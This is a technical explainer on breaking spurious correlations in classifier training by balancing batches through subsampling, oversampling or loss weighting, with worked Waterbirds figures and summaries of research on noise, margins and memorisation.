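# Sampling training batches to break spurious correlations

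## Spurious correlations and what a balanced batch changes

A classifier is a program that assigns a label to an input, such as a species to a photograph. Most classifiers today learn from labelled examples by searching for whatever in the input predicts the label, and sometimes the best predictor has nothing to do with the label. A spurious correlation is a link of this sort, which holds in the training data but may not hold elsewhere. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, a survey by Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), gives the example of networks meant to recognise pneumonia that relied on metal tokens in chest X-rays from different hospitals instead of signs of the disease.

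Resampling is one of the simpler remedies. A model trains on a few dozen examples at a time, and whoever runs the training can choose those examples so that the misleading feature no longer predicts the label. How well this works depends on many details, but the idea itself involves only some counting.

### Waterbirds

Waterbirds is the usual example dataset. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) made it for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of one collection of photographs and pasting them onto scenes from another. The water scenes are oceans and lakes, and the land scenes are bamboo and broadleaf forests. Birds such as gulls, pelicans and mallards are labeled "waterbird", and all other species are labeled "landbird". In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear against water backgrounds and 95% of the landbirds against land backgrounds.

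The background is the spurious attribute: a feature that predicts the label in the training data but need not do so in use. A group consists of all examples that share one label and one value of the spurious attribute, so two kinds of bird and two kinds of background make four groups. The training set holds 3,498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 56 waterbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water, 4,795 images in all. The groups of 184 and 56 are the minority groups, where the background points to the wrong bird. (Anyone who looks these numbers up should know that Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, print them with "land" and "water" exchanged throughout. LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, and *SAGE* (2026) have them the right way round.)

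Labeling the images based only on the background, with "landbird" for forest and "waterbird" for water, gives the right answer for 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of the 4,795 images, or 95%.

### Ordinary training

Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimisation, or ERM. It looks for the model parameters *w* that make the average loss over the training data as small as possible:

(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ; w), yᵢ)

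Here f(xᵢ; w) is the model's output for example i, yᵢ is the true label, and the loss ℓ is a number that grows as the output gets further from the label. Nobody can solve this problem exactly for a deep network. *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (Bottou, Curtis and Nocedal, 2016) explains that practitioners use gradients instead. They compute the direction in which a small change of *w* would raise the loss fastest, then take a small step in the opposite direction.

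Computing that direction over the whole dataset for every step is slow. Stochastic gradient descent estimates it from a mini-batch, a small random sample B of the data, and updates the parameters by

w ← w − η · (1/|B|) Σ ∇ℓᵢ, summed over the examples i in B,

where η is the step size. A random batch gives the right direction on average. Split that average by group and it reads Σ αg ∇Lg, where Lg is the mean loss on group g and αg is the group's share of the data. On Waterbirds the shares are 73.0% for landbirds on land, 22.0% for waterbirds on water, 3.8% for landbirds on water and 1.2% for waterbirds on land.

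Sagawa and colleagues trained on batches of 128 images. A random batch of that size contains 1.5 waterbirds on land on average, and about 22% of batches contain none (0.9883^128).

The model doesn't have to use the background, since the bird is in the picture too. Ye and colleagues attribute the outcome to ease of learning. They argue that because the training objective has no term for the attribute, the model will favour the attribute if it correlates strongly with the label and is easier to learn than the intended target. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, name three factors that determine how much harm a spurious correlation does: the strength of the association, the difficulty of learning the attribute, and the difficulty of learning the intended target. The last two depend on the model as well as the data. For example,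 a network that receives only greyscale images cannot exploit a correlation between colour and label, however strong it is.

### Distribution shift and worst-group accuracy

A spurious correlation does damage only under distribution shift, when the data in use differ from the training data. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) models the relevant kind of shift as a change in the proportions of groups, from shares αg in the training data to shares βg in the data in use, which are unknown in advance. *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness* (Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues, 2024) defines a narrower "correlation shift", in which P(Z|Y), the frequency of each attribute value given the label, can change, but the label frequencies and the appearance of images within each group stay the same. In Waterbirds, such a shift would keep the proportions of waterbirds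 and landbirds the same but change how often each appears against a land or water background.

Since each group's share of the data is unknown when the model is used, researchers look at the worst case. A model's average loss on a mixture of groups cannot exceed its loss on the worst group in the mixture, so a bound on the worst group's loss holds for every mixture. The standard measure is therefore worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. Yang and colleagues found that it trades off against other measures, including worst-case precision.

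Waterbirds images are made by pasting birds onto backgrounds, so the test set can show each kind of bird equally often on land and on water. It has 2,255 landbirds and 642 waterbirds on each background, which is enough to measure accuracy on waterbirds on land. To compute average accuracy, Sagawa and colleagues weight the four groups' accuracies by the groups' shares of the training set. A rule that looks only at the background then has an average accuracy of 95% and a worst-group accuracy of zero.

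Under ordinary training with standard settings, the ResNet-50, a common image network already trained on another dataset, reached 97.3% accuracy on average and 60.0% on the worst group. In a second run, after a single pass over the data, average accuracy was 93.8% and worst-group accuracy was 6.7%, which is close to the score of the background rule. The network seems to have learned the background first and some of the birds later, though two pairs of numbers are not enough to prove that.

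### Class, group and joint balancing

Balancing replaces the shares αg in the gradient with shares the experimenter chooses. The experimenter can discard examples, draw some more often, or weight the loss. The last two methods are equivalent on average. There are three sets of shares to know about.

Class balancing gives every label equal weight, whatever the spurious attribute. Group balancing gives every group equal weight. Joint balancing makes label Y and attribute Z independent while it keeps the frequency of each, and Schrouff and colleagues define it by the formula

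Q(X,Y,Z) = P(X,Y,Z) · P(Y)P(Z) / P(Y,Z)

where P is the distribution of the training data, X is the input and Q is the new distribution. Summing over X leaves Q(Y,Z) = P(Y)P(Z), which is just what independence means. The inputs within each group keep their distribution, because the weight depends on Y and Z alone.

Here is what each scheme puts, on average, into a batch of 128.

| | Random | Class-balanced | Group-balanced | Jointly balanced |
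|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 93.4 | 60.8 | 32 | 72.9 |
| Landbirds on water | 4.9 | 3.2 | 32 | 25.4 |
| Waterbirds on land | 1.5 | 3.2 | 32 | 22.0 |
| Waterbirds on water | 28.2 | 60.8 | 32 | 7.7 |
| Background rule is right for | 95% | 95% | 50% | 63% |
| Waterbirds among water scenes | 85% | 95% | 50% | 23% |
| Waterbirds among land scenes | 2% | 5% | 50% | 23% |

Class balancing corrects the training set's imbalance of 3,682 landbirds to 1,113 waterbirds, but the class-balanced column shows that the background rule is still right for 95% of the batch. Class balancing multiplies all waterbirds by one number and all landbirds by another, so the split between backgrounds within each class doesn't change. In the training set, the odds of a waterbird rather than a landbird are 1,057 to 184 on water and 56 to 3,498 on land, and the first ratio is about 359 times the second. Class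 balancing multiplies both ratios by 3.3, which leaves the factor of 359 unchanged. Landbirds on water even become rarer, falling from 4.9 to 3.2 per batch. Showing each background equally often, regardless of label, fails for the same reason, and Schrouff and colleagues note that neither kind of balancing makes Y and Z independent.

Group balancing makes the background uninformative about the class within a batch. With 32 images from each group, half the birds on water are waterbirds, and so are half the birds on land. Predicting the class from the background is then only 50% accurate, and a gradient step towards using the background helps on two groups as much as it hurts on the other two. Idrissi and colleagues accordingly expect the correlation between class and attribute to vanish after group balancing. The drawback is that every batch draws 32 images from a pool of only 56 waterbirds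 on land, so the same images repeat often.

Joint balancing makes bird type and background independent in a different way. The formula gives each waterbird on land a weight of 14.7, each landbird on water 5.2, each landbird on land 0.78 and each waterbird on water 0.27. After weighting, 23% of the birds on each background are waterbirds, the same share as in the whole training set. The background rule is still right 63% of the time, even though no correlation remains, because landbirds and land scenes are both common and often coincide by chance. Always answering "landbird" would be right 77% of the time.

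Group balancing and joint balancing coincide only when the labels are equally common and so are the attribute values. When they differ, the choice depends on whether the batches should preserve the label frequencies. A model trained on group-balanced batches sees waterbirds half the time, which will make it more likely to guess waterbird in doubtful cases. This hardly matters for worst-group accuracy, where every group counts equally however rare it is. Sagawa and colleagues and Idrissi and colleagues both balance by group.

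Balancing cannot raise the weight of an empty group, because P(Y,Z) is then zero and the formula divides by it. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) includes a version of Waterbirds with both minority groups removed, so there are no minority examples to sample.

The other limit of balancing is that it sets how many examples come from each group, but not which ones. *Mind the Tail* (2026) tests the effect of that choice while developing a method for picking a small training subset of Waterbirds. Random subsets gave a worst-group accuracy of 52.3%. Subsets with the same group proportions as the paper's own selection, which has a larger share of minority examples, gave 63.7%. With those proportions fixed, using only difficult examples gave 52.2%, and using easy ones gave 64.0%. In this setting, changing the proportions raised accuracy by about eleven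 points, but a bad choice of examples could erase the whole gain. Even with the right examples, balancing cannot remove some correlations.

### Three more benchmarks

Most papers in this literature use three other datasets alongside Waterbirds. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) still uses all four, with worst-group accuracy as the primary measure.

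**CelebA** is a collection of celebrity portraits, and the task is to tell whether the person has blond hair. The spurious attribute is gender, and the smallest group is blond men, with 1,387 of the 162,770 training images.

**MultiNLI** consists of pairs of sentences, and the task is to decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The spurious attribute is the presence of a negation word (*nobody*, *no*, *never* or *nothing*) in the second sentence. Such words are common in contradictions. The smallest group is the 1,521 pairs, out of 206,175, where the second sentence contains a negation word but follows from the first.

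**CivilComments** contains comments on online articles, which the model must classify as toxic or non-toxic. In the four-group version, the spurious attribute is whether a comment mentions any of eight identities, such as female, Muslim or black. The smallest group is toxic comments that mention none of these identities, with 12,731 of about 269,000 comments.

CivilComments has a second version, so scores under that name are not always comparable. The version in *WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks, treats the eight identities separately, and its groups overlap because one comment can mention several identities.

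The four datasets also differ in how well the attribute predicts the label. On Waterbirds, the more likely label depends on the background. On CelebA, 24% of the women and 2% of the men are blond, so "not blond" is the better guess for both. MultiNLI is already class-balanced, with a third of the pairs in each class, yet 76% of the pairs with a negation word are contradictions, compared with 30% of the rest. This is a naturally occurring example of how balancing the classes doesn't necessarily remove a spurious correlation. But negation words occur in only 7% of the pairs, so a model gains little by relying on them.

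Bell and colleagues tried to measure this difference. They trained one model in the ordinary way and another with each example's loss weighted in inverse proportion to the size of its group, then compared how well each fit the worst group in the test data. The logarithm of the ratio of the weighted model's fit to the ordinary model's is high when the spurious correlation is what makes the task hard. This value was 2.39 for CelebA, 1.32 for Waterbirds, 1.00 for CivilComments and −0.15 for MultiNLI, where the weighted model did slightly worse. Yang and colleagues, who sort datasets by type of shift, likewise list a spurious correlation for Waterbirds and CelebA but only imbalances for MultiNLI and their version of CivilComments.

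Results on one benchmark therefore don't carry over well to another. Bell and colleagues found only a mild correlation between methods' scores on Waterbirds and on CelebA, and the method that came first on Waterbirds came second to last on NICO++, another image dataset. Waterbirds and CelebA are better tests than MultiNLI of whether balancing has broken a spurious correlation. A gain on MultiNLI may well be real, but it is weak evidence that balancing has broken such a correlation.

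## Three ways to balance groups: subsampling, oversampling and loss weighting

The three ways to balance groups are subsampling (discarding images from the larger groups), oversampling (drawing images of the smaller groups more often) and loss weighting (counting some images more heavily). They differ in how much of the data they use and how much a single training step varies from the average.

Papers use different names for these three methods, so two papers that both recommend "reweighting" may be recommending different things. Idrissi and colleagues use "reweighting" for oversampling, because the weights apply to the probability of drawing an example. An, Ying and Zhu (2020), in *Why Resampling Outperforms Reweighting for Correcting Sampling Bias with Stochastic Gradients*, use "reweighting" for loss weighting and "resampling" for both subsampling and oversampling. In *DeconDTN-Toolkit*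 (2026), which describes a software library, "re-sample" means discarding data. LaBonte and colleagues call the three methods subsetting, upsampling and upweighting. Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Upsample or Upweight?*, use "Temperature Sampling" for a kind of oversampling and "Scalarization" for loss weighting.

In the formulas below, n is the number of training examples, ng the number in group g, and K the number of groups. As before, αg = ng/n is group g's share of the data. Its share after balancing is qg, which is 1/K for group balancing and P(Y)P(Z) for joint balancing.

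### Subsampling

For group balancing, the procedure is:

1. Find the size of the smallest group, m = min ng.
2. Keep m examples from every group, chosen at random without replacement, and discard the rest.
3. Train in the ordinary way on the K·m examples that remain.

Subsampling cuts each of the four Waterbirds groups to 56 images, the number of waterbirds on land, which leaves 224 of the 4,795 images. Idrissi and colleagues choose this subset once, before training starts, so they never train the network on the other 4,571 images. Redrawing the subset on every pass over the data would gradually bring those images into training.

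Joint balancing uses a slightly larger subset. The 56 waterbirds on land still limit its size, but the other groups no longer have to match them in number. Keeping all 56 allows about 185 landbirds on land, 65 landbirds on water and 20 waterbirds on water, or 326 images in all.

Discarding 95% of a dataset is wasteful, but it makes training fast. Idrissi and colleagues report 5 minutes per epoch (one pass over the training set) for group subsampling and 33 for group oversampling. Much of that difference is because subsampling leaves fewer examples in each epoch.

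### Oversampling

Oversampling keeps every image and changes how often each one comes up:

1. Pick a group at random, with probability qg for group g.
2. Pick one of that group's ng examples at random, and leave it in the pool so that it can come up again.
3. Repeat until the batch is full, then take an ordinary gradient step.

Each draw selects a given example in group g with probability qg/ng, so over n draws that example appears n·qg/ng = qg/αg times on average. With group balancing on Waterbirds, a round of 4,795 draws includes each waterbird on land about 21 times on average, each landbird on water 6.5 times, each waterbird on water 1.1 times and each landbird on land 0.34 times. About 71% of the landbirds on land don't appear in a given round, but the missing ones change from round to round, and after ten rounds only about 3% have never appeared.

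Subsampling repeats the 56 waterbirds on land as heavily as oversampling does, because 4,795 draws from a subset of 224 images show each image 21 times. Oversampling adds variety in the larger groups. Over the same number of draws, subsampling shows the same 56 landbirds on land 21 times each, while oversampling shows about 1,000 different ones. With either method, a network can memorise the images that it sees so often.

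The groups don't have to be sampled in equal shares. In *Common Sense Bias Modeling for Classification Tasks*, Zhang, Fryer and colleagues (2024) choose sampling probabilities that make the spurious feature equally common whether or not the target is present. Group balancing and joint balancing also achieve this.

Temperature sampling weakens the spurious correlation but removes it only in the limit of infinite temperature. Li and colleagues use it to balance languages, setting the sampling probability qg of each group in proportion to ng^(1/τ), where ng is the group's size and τ is the temperature. A temperature of 1 leaves the natural shares unchanged, and the shares approach equality as τ grows. On Waterbirds, the odds that a bird is a waterbird are 359 times as high on water as on land. Temperature sampling reduces this factor to 359^(1/τ), which is still 19 at τ = 2 and 3.2 at τ = 5.

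### Balanced on average or balanced exactly

The steps above balance a batch only in expectation. In a batch of 128, the number of waterbirds on land averages 32 with a standard deviation of 4.9, so counts of 25 or 40 are not unusual. The background therefore still predicts the label slightly better or worse than chance in any one batch, but these errors cancel over many batches.

The alternative is a fixed quota of 32 images from each group in every batch. The expected gradient is the same, but a quota removes the noise caused by varying group proportions. The quota matters more for small batches. With random group choice, a batch of 8 has a 10% chance of containing no waterbird on land (0.75^8), whereas a quota guarantees two.

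Quotas can be awkward because the batch size has to be a multiple of the number of groups, and joint balancing requires fractions of an image, such as 7.7 waterbirds on water in a batch of 128. Idrissi and colleagues, who balance in expectation, try batch sizes as small as 2, too small to hold one image from each of four groups.

### Loss weighting

Here the batches stay random and the correction happens afterwards:

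1. Draw a batch B from the data at its natural rates.
2. Multiply the loss of each example by its group's weight, wg = qg/αg.
3. Take a gradient step on the weighted average, (1/|B|) Σ wg(i) ℓi, where g(i) is the group of example i.

Group balancing weights the loss on each example in group g by n/(K·ng). On Waterbirds, the weights are 21.4 for waterbirds on land, 6.5 for landbirds on water, 1.1 for waterbirds on water and 0.34 for landbirds on land. These weights equal the average number of times oversampling shows each example, because both are qg/αg. Joint balancing gives less extreme weights, with a maximum of 14.7.

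Weights defined this way average 1 over the dataset. LaBonte and colleagues, who balance classes, instead give the larger class a weight of 1 and the smaller class the ratio of the class sizes, which is 3.31 on Waterbirds. The proportions are right, but the average weight is now 1.54, so in plain gradient descent every step is 54% longer. (They train with AdamW, an optimiser that rescales gradients by their recent size, so a constant factor makes little difference there.)

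Large weights can make training unstable, so some researchers cap them. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) applies the formula n/(K·ng) to groups that its method infers, and sets a maximum weight for each dataset. A cap leaves the groups less balanced. With a cap of 10 on Waterbirds, for example, waterbirds on land would carry 13% of the total weight instead of 25%.

### Effective sample size

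A weighted average over 4,795 images is less reliable than an unweighted one, since a few images dominate it. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted examples that would give an average with the same variance, assuming that every example is equally variable:

(Σ wi)² / Σ wi²

On Waterbirds, the effective sample size is about 652 with group-balancing weights and about 1,192 with joint-balancing weights. This difference is one reason to prefer joint balancing when the label frequencies will be similar in training and when the model is used.

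The rarest group accounts for most of the loss in effective sample size. For four groups of equal total weight, the formula simplifies to 16 / Σ(1/ng), and the 56 waterbirds on land contribute 73% of that sum. Even with unlimited images of the other three groups, the effective sample size could not exceed 16 × 56 = 896. Adding 40 images of waterbirds on land would raise it more than adding any number of images of landbirds on land.

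Oversampling has the same limit, because in the long run it minimises the same weighted average over the same images. The three methods compare as follows when used to balance groups.

| | Subsampling | Oversampling | Loss weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images available to training | 224 | 4,795 | 4,795 |
| Showings of each waterbird on land in 4,795 draws | 21.4 | 21.4 | 1 |
| Showings of each landbird on land in 4,795 draws | 21.4 for the 56 kept, 0 for the rest | 0.34 | 1 |
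| Loss weight of a waterbird on land | 1 | 1 | 21.4 |
| Waterbirds on land in a batch of 128, on average | 32 | 32 | 1.5 |
| Effective sample size | 224 | 652 | 652 |

### Equal averages, unequal noise

Oversampling and loss weighting have the same expected gradient. Oversampling draws group g with probability qg, so its expected gradient is Σ qg ∇Lg. Loss weighting draws the group with probability αg and multiplies its gradient by qg/αg, and the αg cancels:

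Σ αg · (qg/αg) · ∇Lg = Σ qg ∇Lg

Li and colleagues prove that oversampling and loss weighting would be identical if every step used the whole dataset, but they can behave very differently with mini-batches. Under oversampling, the total weight of waterbirds on land in a batch of 128 averages about 32, with a standard deviation of about 5. Under loss weighting, a batch contains at most a handful of them, and each counts about 21 times. Their total weight is 0 in 22% of batches, 21 in 34%, 43 in 25%, and 64 or more in 19%. The average is also 32, but the standard deviation is 26.

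An and colleagues put this into formulas. They assume that all members of a group have the same loss, and they consider steps that use a single example. Written for the size of the gradient, the variances are

- oversampling: Σ qg ‖∇Lg‖² − ‖∇L‖²
- loss weighting: Σ (qg²/αg) ‖∇Lg‖² − ‖∇L‖²

where ∇L is the expected gradient. Only the first term differs. If all four Waterbirds groups had gradients of the same size, that term would be 7.35 times larger with loss weighting, and 7.35 is also the ratio of the actual sample size to the effective one (4,795/652).

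Subtracting one formula from the other gives Σ qg (wg − 1) ‖∇Lg‖². The difference is positive when the groups with weights above 1 have the larger gradients, as is likely while the model still gets the minority groups wrong. It would be negative, making loss weighting the less noisy method, if the only remaining errors were on landbirds on land, whose weight is 0.34.

Li and colleagues state as a theorem that loss weighting never has the lower variance. The theorem can't hold for every set of gradients, so it must rest on an assumption about their sizes. Li and colleagues' plot of the variance uses Σ qg²/αg, the formula for gradients of equal size.

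### An, Ying and Zhu's two minima

Extra noise can slow training down. An and colleagues argue that it can also lead training to the wrong solution, and they give an example that can be followed by hand.

The model has one parameter, θ, and there are two groups. The loss of group 1 is ½(θ + 1)² − ½ when θ is at most 0, and zero otherwise. The loss of group 2 is ½(θ − 1)² − ½ when θ is above 0, and zero otherwise. The combined loss has two minima, at θ = −1 and θ = 1. The target shares are 0.4 for group 1 and 0.6 for group 2, which makes θ = 1 the better solution. In the sample, however, the shares are 0.9 for group 1 and 0.1 for group 2.

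Suppose training starts at θ = 1.1, close to the better minimum, with a step size of η = 0.5 and one example per step. Under loss weighting, nine draws in ten come from group 1, whose gradient here is zero, so they leave θ unchanged. The rest come from group 2 and have a weight of 0.6/0.1 = 6. Each of these steps multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − 0.5 × 6 = −2, so θ jumps over the minimum and lands twice as far away on the other side. Successive draws from group 2 take θ from 1.1 to 0.8, 1.4, 0.2, 2.6 and then −2.2, which is in the other valley. There, group 1 has a weight of only 0.44, so each of its draws moves θ 22% closer to −1, and θ never leaves that valley.

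Oversampling draws 60% of its examples from group 2 and gives each a weight of 1. Each of these draws halves the parameter's distance to θ = 1, so the parameter settles at the correct value.

An and colleagues call a minimum stable if the expected squared distance from it never grows beyond its starting value. For the minimum that belongs to group g, they derive these conditions:

- oversampling: (1 − ηqg)² + η² qg(1 − qg) ≤ 1
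- loss weighting: (1 − ηqg)² + η² αg(1 − αg)(qg/αg)² ≤ 1

The first term in each is the effect of the average step, and the second is the effect of the noise. Multiplying out gives η ≤ 2 for oversampling, regardless of the shares, and η ≤ 2αg/qg for loss weighting, which is 2 divided by the group's weight.

With equal target shares and a 90/10 sample, oversampling is therefore stable at both minima for step sizes up to 2. Loss weighting is stable up to 0.4 at the rare group's minimum and up to 3.6 at the common group's. At step sizes between 0.4 and 3.6, loss weighting can settle only in the common group's minimum, even though the weights are meant to balance the groups.

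The obvious response is to take smaller steps. An and colleagues study this case in a second example, with V-shaped losses, by approximating gradient descent as a continuous random process. In the long run, oversampling is more likely to be at the better minimum. Loss weighting is more likely to be at the worse one if the sample is skewed enough, because the noise is greater around the rare group's minimum and moves the parameter out of it more easily. This difference may take a very long time to appear, however. In their simulations with a 90/10 sample, oversampling is the more reliable method only for step sizes of about 0.12 and above.

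### From one parameter to deep networks

Several features of the example exaggerate the problem. Each group has its own valley, and no value of θ suits both, whereas a deep network can usually fit all four Waterbirds groups at once. The example also uses plain gradient descent with a constant step size. An and colleagues say it is an open problem how such a process behaves in many dimensions when the noise depends on the parameters. Their own multidimensional result covers only noise that is constant within each region.

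Batch size matters too. The stability conditions are for steps that use one example, and averaging over a batch of B independent draws shrinks the noise. Redoing the calculation for batches gives these limits:

- oversampling: η ≤ 2 / (qg + (1 − qg)/B)
- loss weighting: η ≤ 2 / (qg + qg(1 − αg)/(αg·B))

For the 90/10 sample with equal target shares, increasing the batch size to 128 changes the limits from 2 and 0.4 to 4.0 and 3.7, so they almost match. The difference persists at larger batch sizes for a group as rare as the waterbirds on land. The limit for that group under loss weighting is 21 times lower with single examples (0.09 against 2), 3.3 times lower at a batch size of 32, and 1.6 times lower at 128. The instability is therefore mainly a problem of small batches and very rare groups.

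An and colleagues also ran three experiments on more realistic problems. In one, a three-layer network predicted which bank customers would open a term deposit, from data with 4,640 who did and 36,548 who didn't. They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that the network scores a random customer who opened a deposit above a random one who didn't. Its average over ten runs was 0.928 without correction, 0.931 with loss weighting and 0.952 with oversampling.

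In another experiment, a three-layer network predicted Californian house prices from 11,767 cheap districts and 1,726 expensive ones. The average error over ten runs was about 103,900 without correction and 79,700 with oversampling. Loss weighting gave 93,600 with weights for a 7:1 ratio, which is close to the true ratio. Its best result was 90,400, with weights for 9:1. (The paper labels these figures mean squared errors, but they are probably the square roots, since otherwise a typical error would be below 330 dollars.) Oversampling also varied least between runs, with a standard deviation of 1,900, compared with 2,500 to 3,800 for loss weighting.

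The last experiment was a reinforcement learning task with no neural network. The task was to estimate the long-term value of 32 states under one policy, using data that a different policy had generated. As the two policies became more different, the estimates from loss weighting got worse, while those from resampling hardly changed.

All three results favour resampling, but none of these datasets has a spurious attribute, and the networks are small. The bank experiment also used the default settings of the Adam optimiser for every method. Loss weighting needs smaller steps, so comparing the methods at one step size may put it at a disadvantage that tuning would reduce.

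Li and colleagues provide a better test for deep networks. They trained translation models on English to Romanian, which had only 600,000 sentence pairs, together with a much larger language pair, such as English to Czech with 56 million. At the highest temperature they tried, τ = 5, the equivalent loss weight for Romanian is about 27, not far from the 21 for waterbirds on land. The size of the gradient varied much less between batches with oversampling (a variance of 0.62) than with loss weighting (2.25). Models also learned faster with oversampling at every temperature, and the difference grew as the temperature rose. However, they were more prone to overfit Romanian, and given enough training both methods reached the same validation loss.

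So the extra noise does occur in large networks, even with Adam, but in this case it slowed training without leading to a worse solution. *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model* (2021) likewise attributes the greater stability of oversampling to its less variable updates, while treating the two methods as different ways to minimise the same objective.

On the spurious-correlation benchmarks, LaBonte and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy rose and fell in much the same way whether they balanced classes by oversampling or by loss weighting. They fine-tuned pretrained image and language models with AdamW and batches of 32. But class balancing is an easy case because the weight ratios are small (3.3 on Waterbirds, 5.7 on CelebA and 7.9 on CivilComments). Group balancing on Waterbirds weights a waterbird on land 62 times as heavily as a landbird on land. At that ratio,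 the choice between the two methods is more likely to matter, especially with small batches.

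## Why balanced training can fail when the model memorises

Weights on examples matter when a model has to make some errors, because they determine which errors add most to the loss. But a large network may be able to fit all 4,795 Waterbirds images. It can then push every term of the weighted loss towards zero at the same time, and a weight of 21 on a waterbird on land multiplies a number that is already tiny. Whether balancing still has an effect depends on how training proceeds and when it stops.

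### The maximum-margin classifier

The problem is clearest in a linear classifier, which computes a score w·x from the input features x and picks a class by the score's sign. Logistic regression trains it with the loss log(1 + exp(−y w·x)), where the label y is +1 or −1. If the training data are linearly separable, some w classifies every example correctly, and doubling that w lowers the loss on every example without changing any prediction. Training without regularisation therefore keeps increasing the length of w, and only its direction converges.

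*What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (Byrd and Lipton, 2018) starts from a proof by Soudry and colleagues that this direction converges to the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest training examples. That boundary depends on where the examples are, not on how many copies there are or how much each one counts, so neither oversampling nor loss weighting can move it.

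An example with two images shows how the influence of the weights fades. Describe each image by a single number, with a landbird at x = 0 and a waterbird at x = 1, and let the score be w(x − b), so that b is the boundary. The maximum-margin boundary is at 0.5. Now give the waterbird c times the weight of the landbird. Once w is large, the loss is close to exp(−wb) + c·exp(−w(1 − b)), and for a fixed w the best boundary is

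b = ½ − ln(c) / (2w)

Group balancing weights a waterbird on land 62 times as heavily as a landbird on land, so c = 62. The boundary is then at 0.29 when w = 10, 0.48 when w = 100 and 0.498 when w = 1,000. The extra weight shifts the boundary in the waterbird's favour, but by less as w grows.

This can take a very long time because the gradient shrinks exponentially as w grows, so w increases only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Going from a thousand steps to a million roughly doubles w and halves the shift in the boundary. In practice, training stops long before the weights become irrelevant.

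Subsampling works differently because it removes examples. If there is another landbird at x = −0.4 and subsampling discards the one at 0, the maximum-margin boundary moves from 0.5 to 0.3. Idrissi and colleagues argue that subsampling in general probably discards some of the examples that determine the boundary, so it can change the classifier even without regularisation.

Regularisation gives the example weights a lasting effect. Weight decay, which penalises large parameters, stops w from growing indefinitely, so the term ln(c)/(2w) never vanishes. But the strength of the weight decay then partly determines how much the example weights affect the result. Byrd and Lipton find this unsatisfactory because practitioners have no way of knowing how much weight decay will produce the intended correction.

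### Cats, dogs and paraphrases

The proofs that Byrd and Lipton cite cover only linear networks, so they tested whether ordinary deep networks behave the same way. They trained a convolutional network to tell cats from dogs, with 5,000 images of each, and weighted the two classes at ratios from 1:256 to 256:1. Early in training, the class weights strongly affected how many test images the network labelled as dogs. After 1,000 passes over the data, Byrd and Lipton found no clear relationship between the class weights and that number.

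The same thing eventually happened with BERT, a pretrained language model, when it was fine-tuned to recognise paraphrases. People usually fine-tune BERT for three or four epochs on such a task, but under the more extreme weights the predictions took over 100 epochs to settle. A practitioner who stops at the usual point would still see the weights have an effect.

Byrd and Lipton also report that differently weighted networks agreed with each other on 82% of test images on average, while networks with the same weights but different random seeds agreed on 78%. This comparison makes the weights seem to matter less than they do, because the 82% is the agreement between majority votes over nine seeds, which average out the randomness between runs, while the 78% is the agreement between single runs.

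Weight decay preserved some of the effect of the importance weights, but dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, did not. Batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal signals using the statistics of each batch, also preserved some of the effect, though Byrd and Lipton could not determine why. This result matters for the benchmarks here because the ResNet-50 commonly used on Waterbirds has batch normalisation.

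They then made the classes unequal by discarding cats or dogs. The network assigned more test images to the class with more distinct training images, and weighting the loss to compensate did not remove this lasting effect. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) later explained these results formally in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, based on the tendency of gradient descent to find solutions with large margins.

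### Why memorising favours the background

These experiments concern classes, and a maximum-margin classifier isn't necessarily bad. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) explains why it can be bad for minority groups.

"An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations" tests networks of increasing width on CelebA, with the loss weighted to balance the groups. The narrowest network made errors on the training set but reached 74.4% worst-group accuracy on the test set. Networks wide enough to fit every training image had higher average accuracy, but their worst-group accuracy was below 40%. The paper also tests a linear classifier on Waterbirds, trained on random combinations of features from a fixed network. Its worst-group accuracy was 73.4% with 90 combinations and at most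 57.6% with enough combinations to fit all the training data.

Sagawa and colleagues attribute the decline to how memorising affects the length of the weight vector w. A large model can fit a difficult image by using details that no other image shares, but this makes w longer. The maximum-margin classifier is the shortest w that gives every example a margin of at least 1, so it tends to memorise as few images as possible.

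On Waterbirds, a model that relies on the background has to memorise the 240 images where the background is misleading, while one that relies on the bird has to memorise the images where the bird is hard to make out. Suppose, for illustration, that these are 10% of all images, or about 480. Relying on the background then requires less memorisation. Loss weighting doesn't change either number, since a heavily weighted image is still one image to memorise. But subsampling to 56 images per group leaves 112 images with a misleading background and only about 22 with an unclear bird, so relying on the bird now requires less memorisation.

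The mathematical version bounds the squared length of w. This squared length can be as small as a constant plus a term proportional to the number of minority examples if the model relies on the spurious feature, but it must grow in proportion to the size of the whole dataset if the model relies on the real feature. The resulting theorem covers an extreme case, with at most one minority example in 2,001. In that case, a large enough model misclassifies at least two thirds of the worst group, while a model that cannot memorise misclassifies less than a quarter.

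Simulations show the same pattern at more realistic proportions. With 10% minority examples and a spurious feature much less noisy than the real one, worst-group accuracy was 71.5% for the best small model and about 45% for large ones. When the groups were equal in size, large models did better than every small one. Increasing model size was harmful only when the majority groups were large enough and the spurious feature was informative enough.

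Subsampling reversed the effect of model size on the real datasets too. On CelebA, a large network trained on a group-balanced subset of 3.4% of the images reached a worst-group accuracy of 84.9%, about ten points above the best small network trained on all the data with loss weighting. Average accuracy was about 89% for both.

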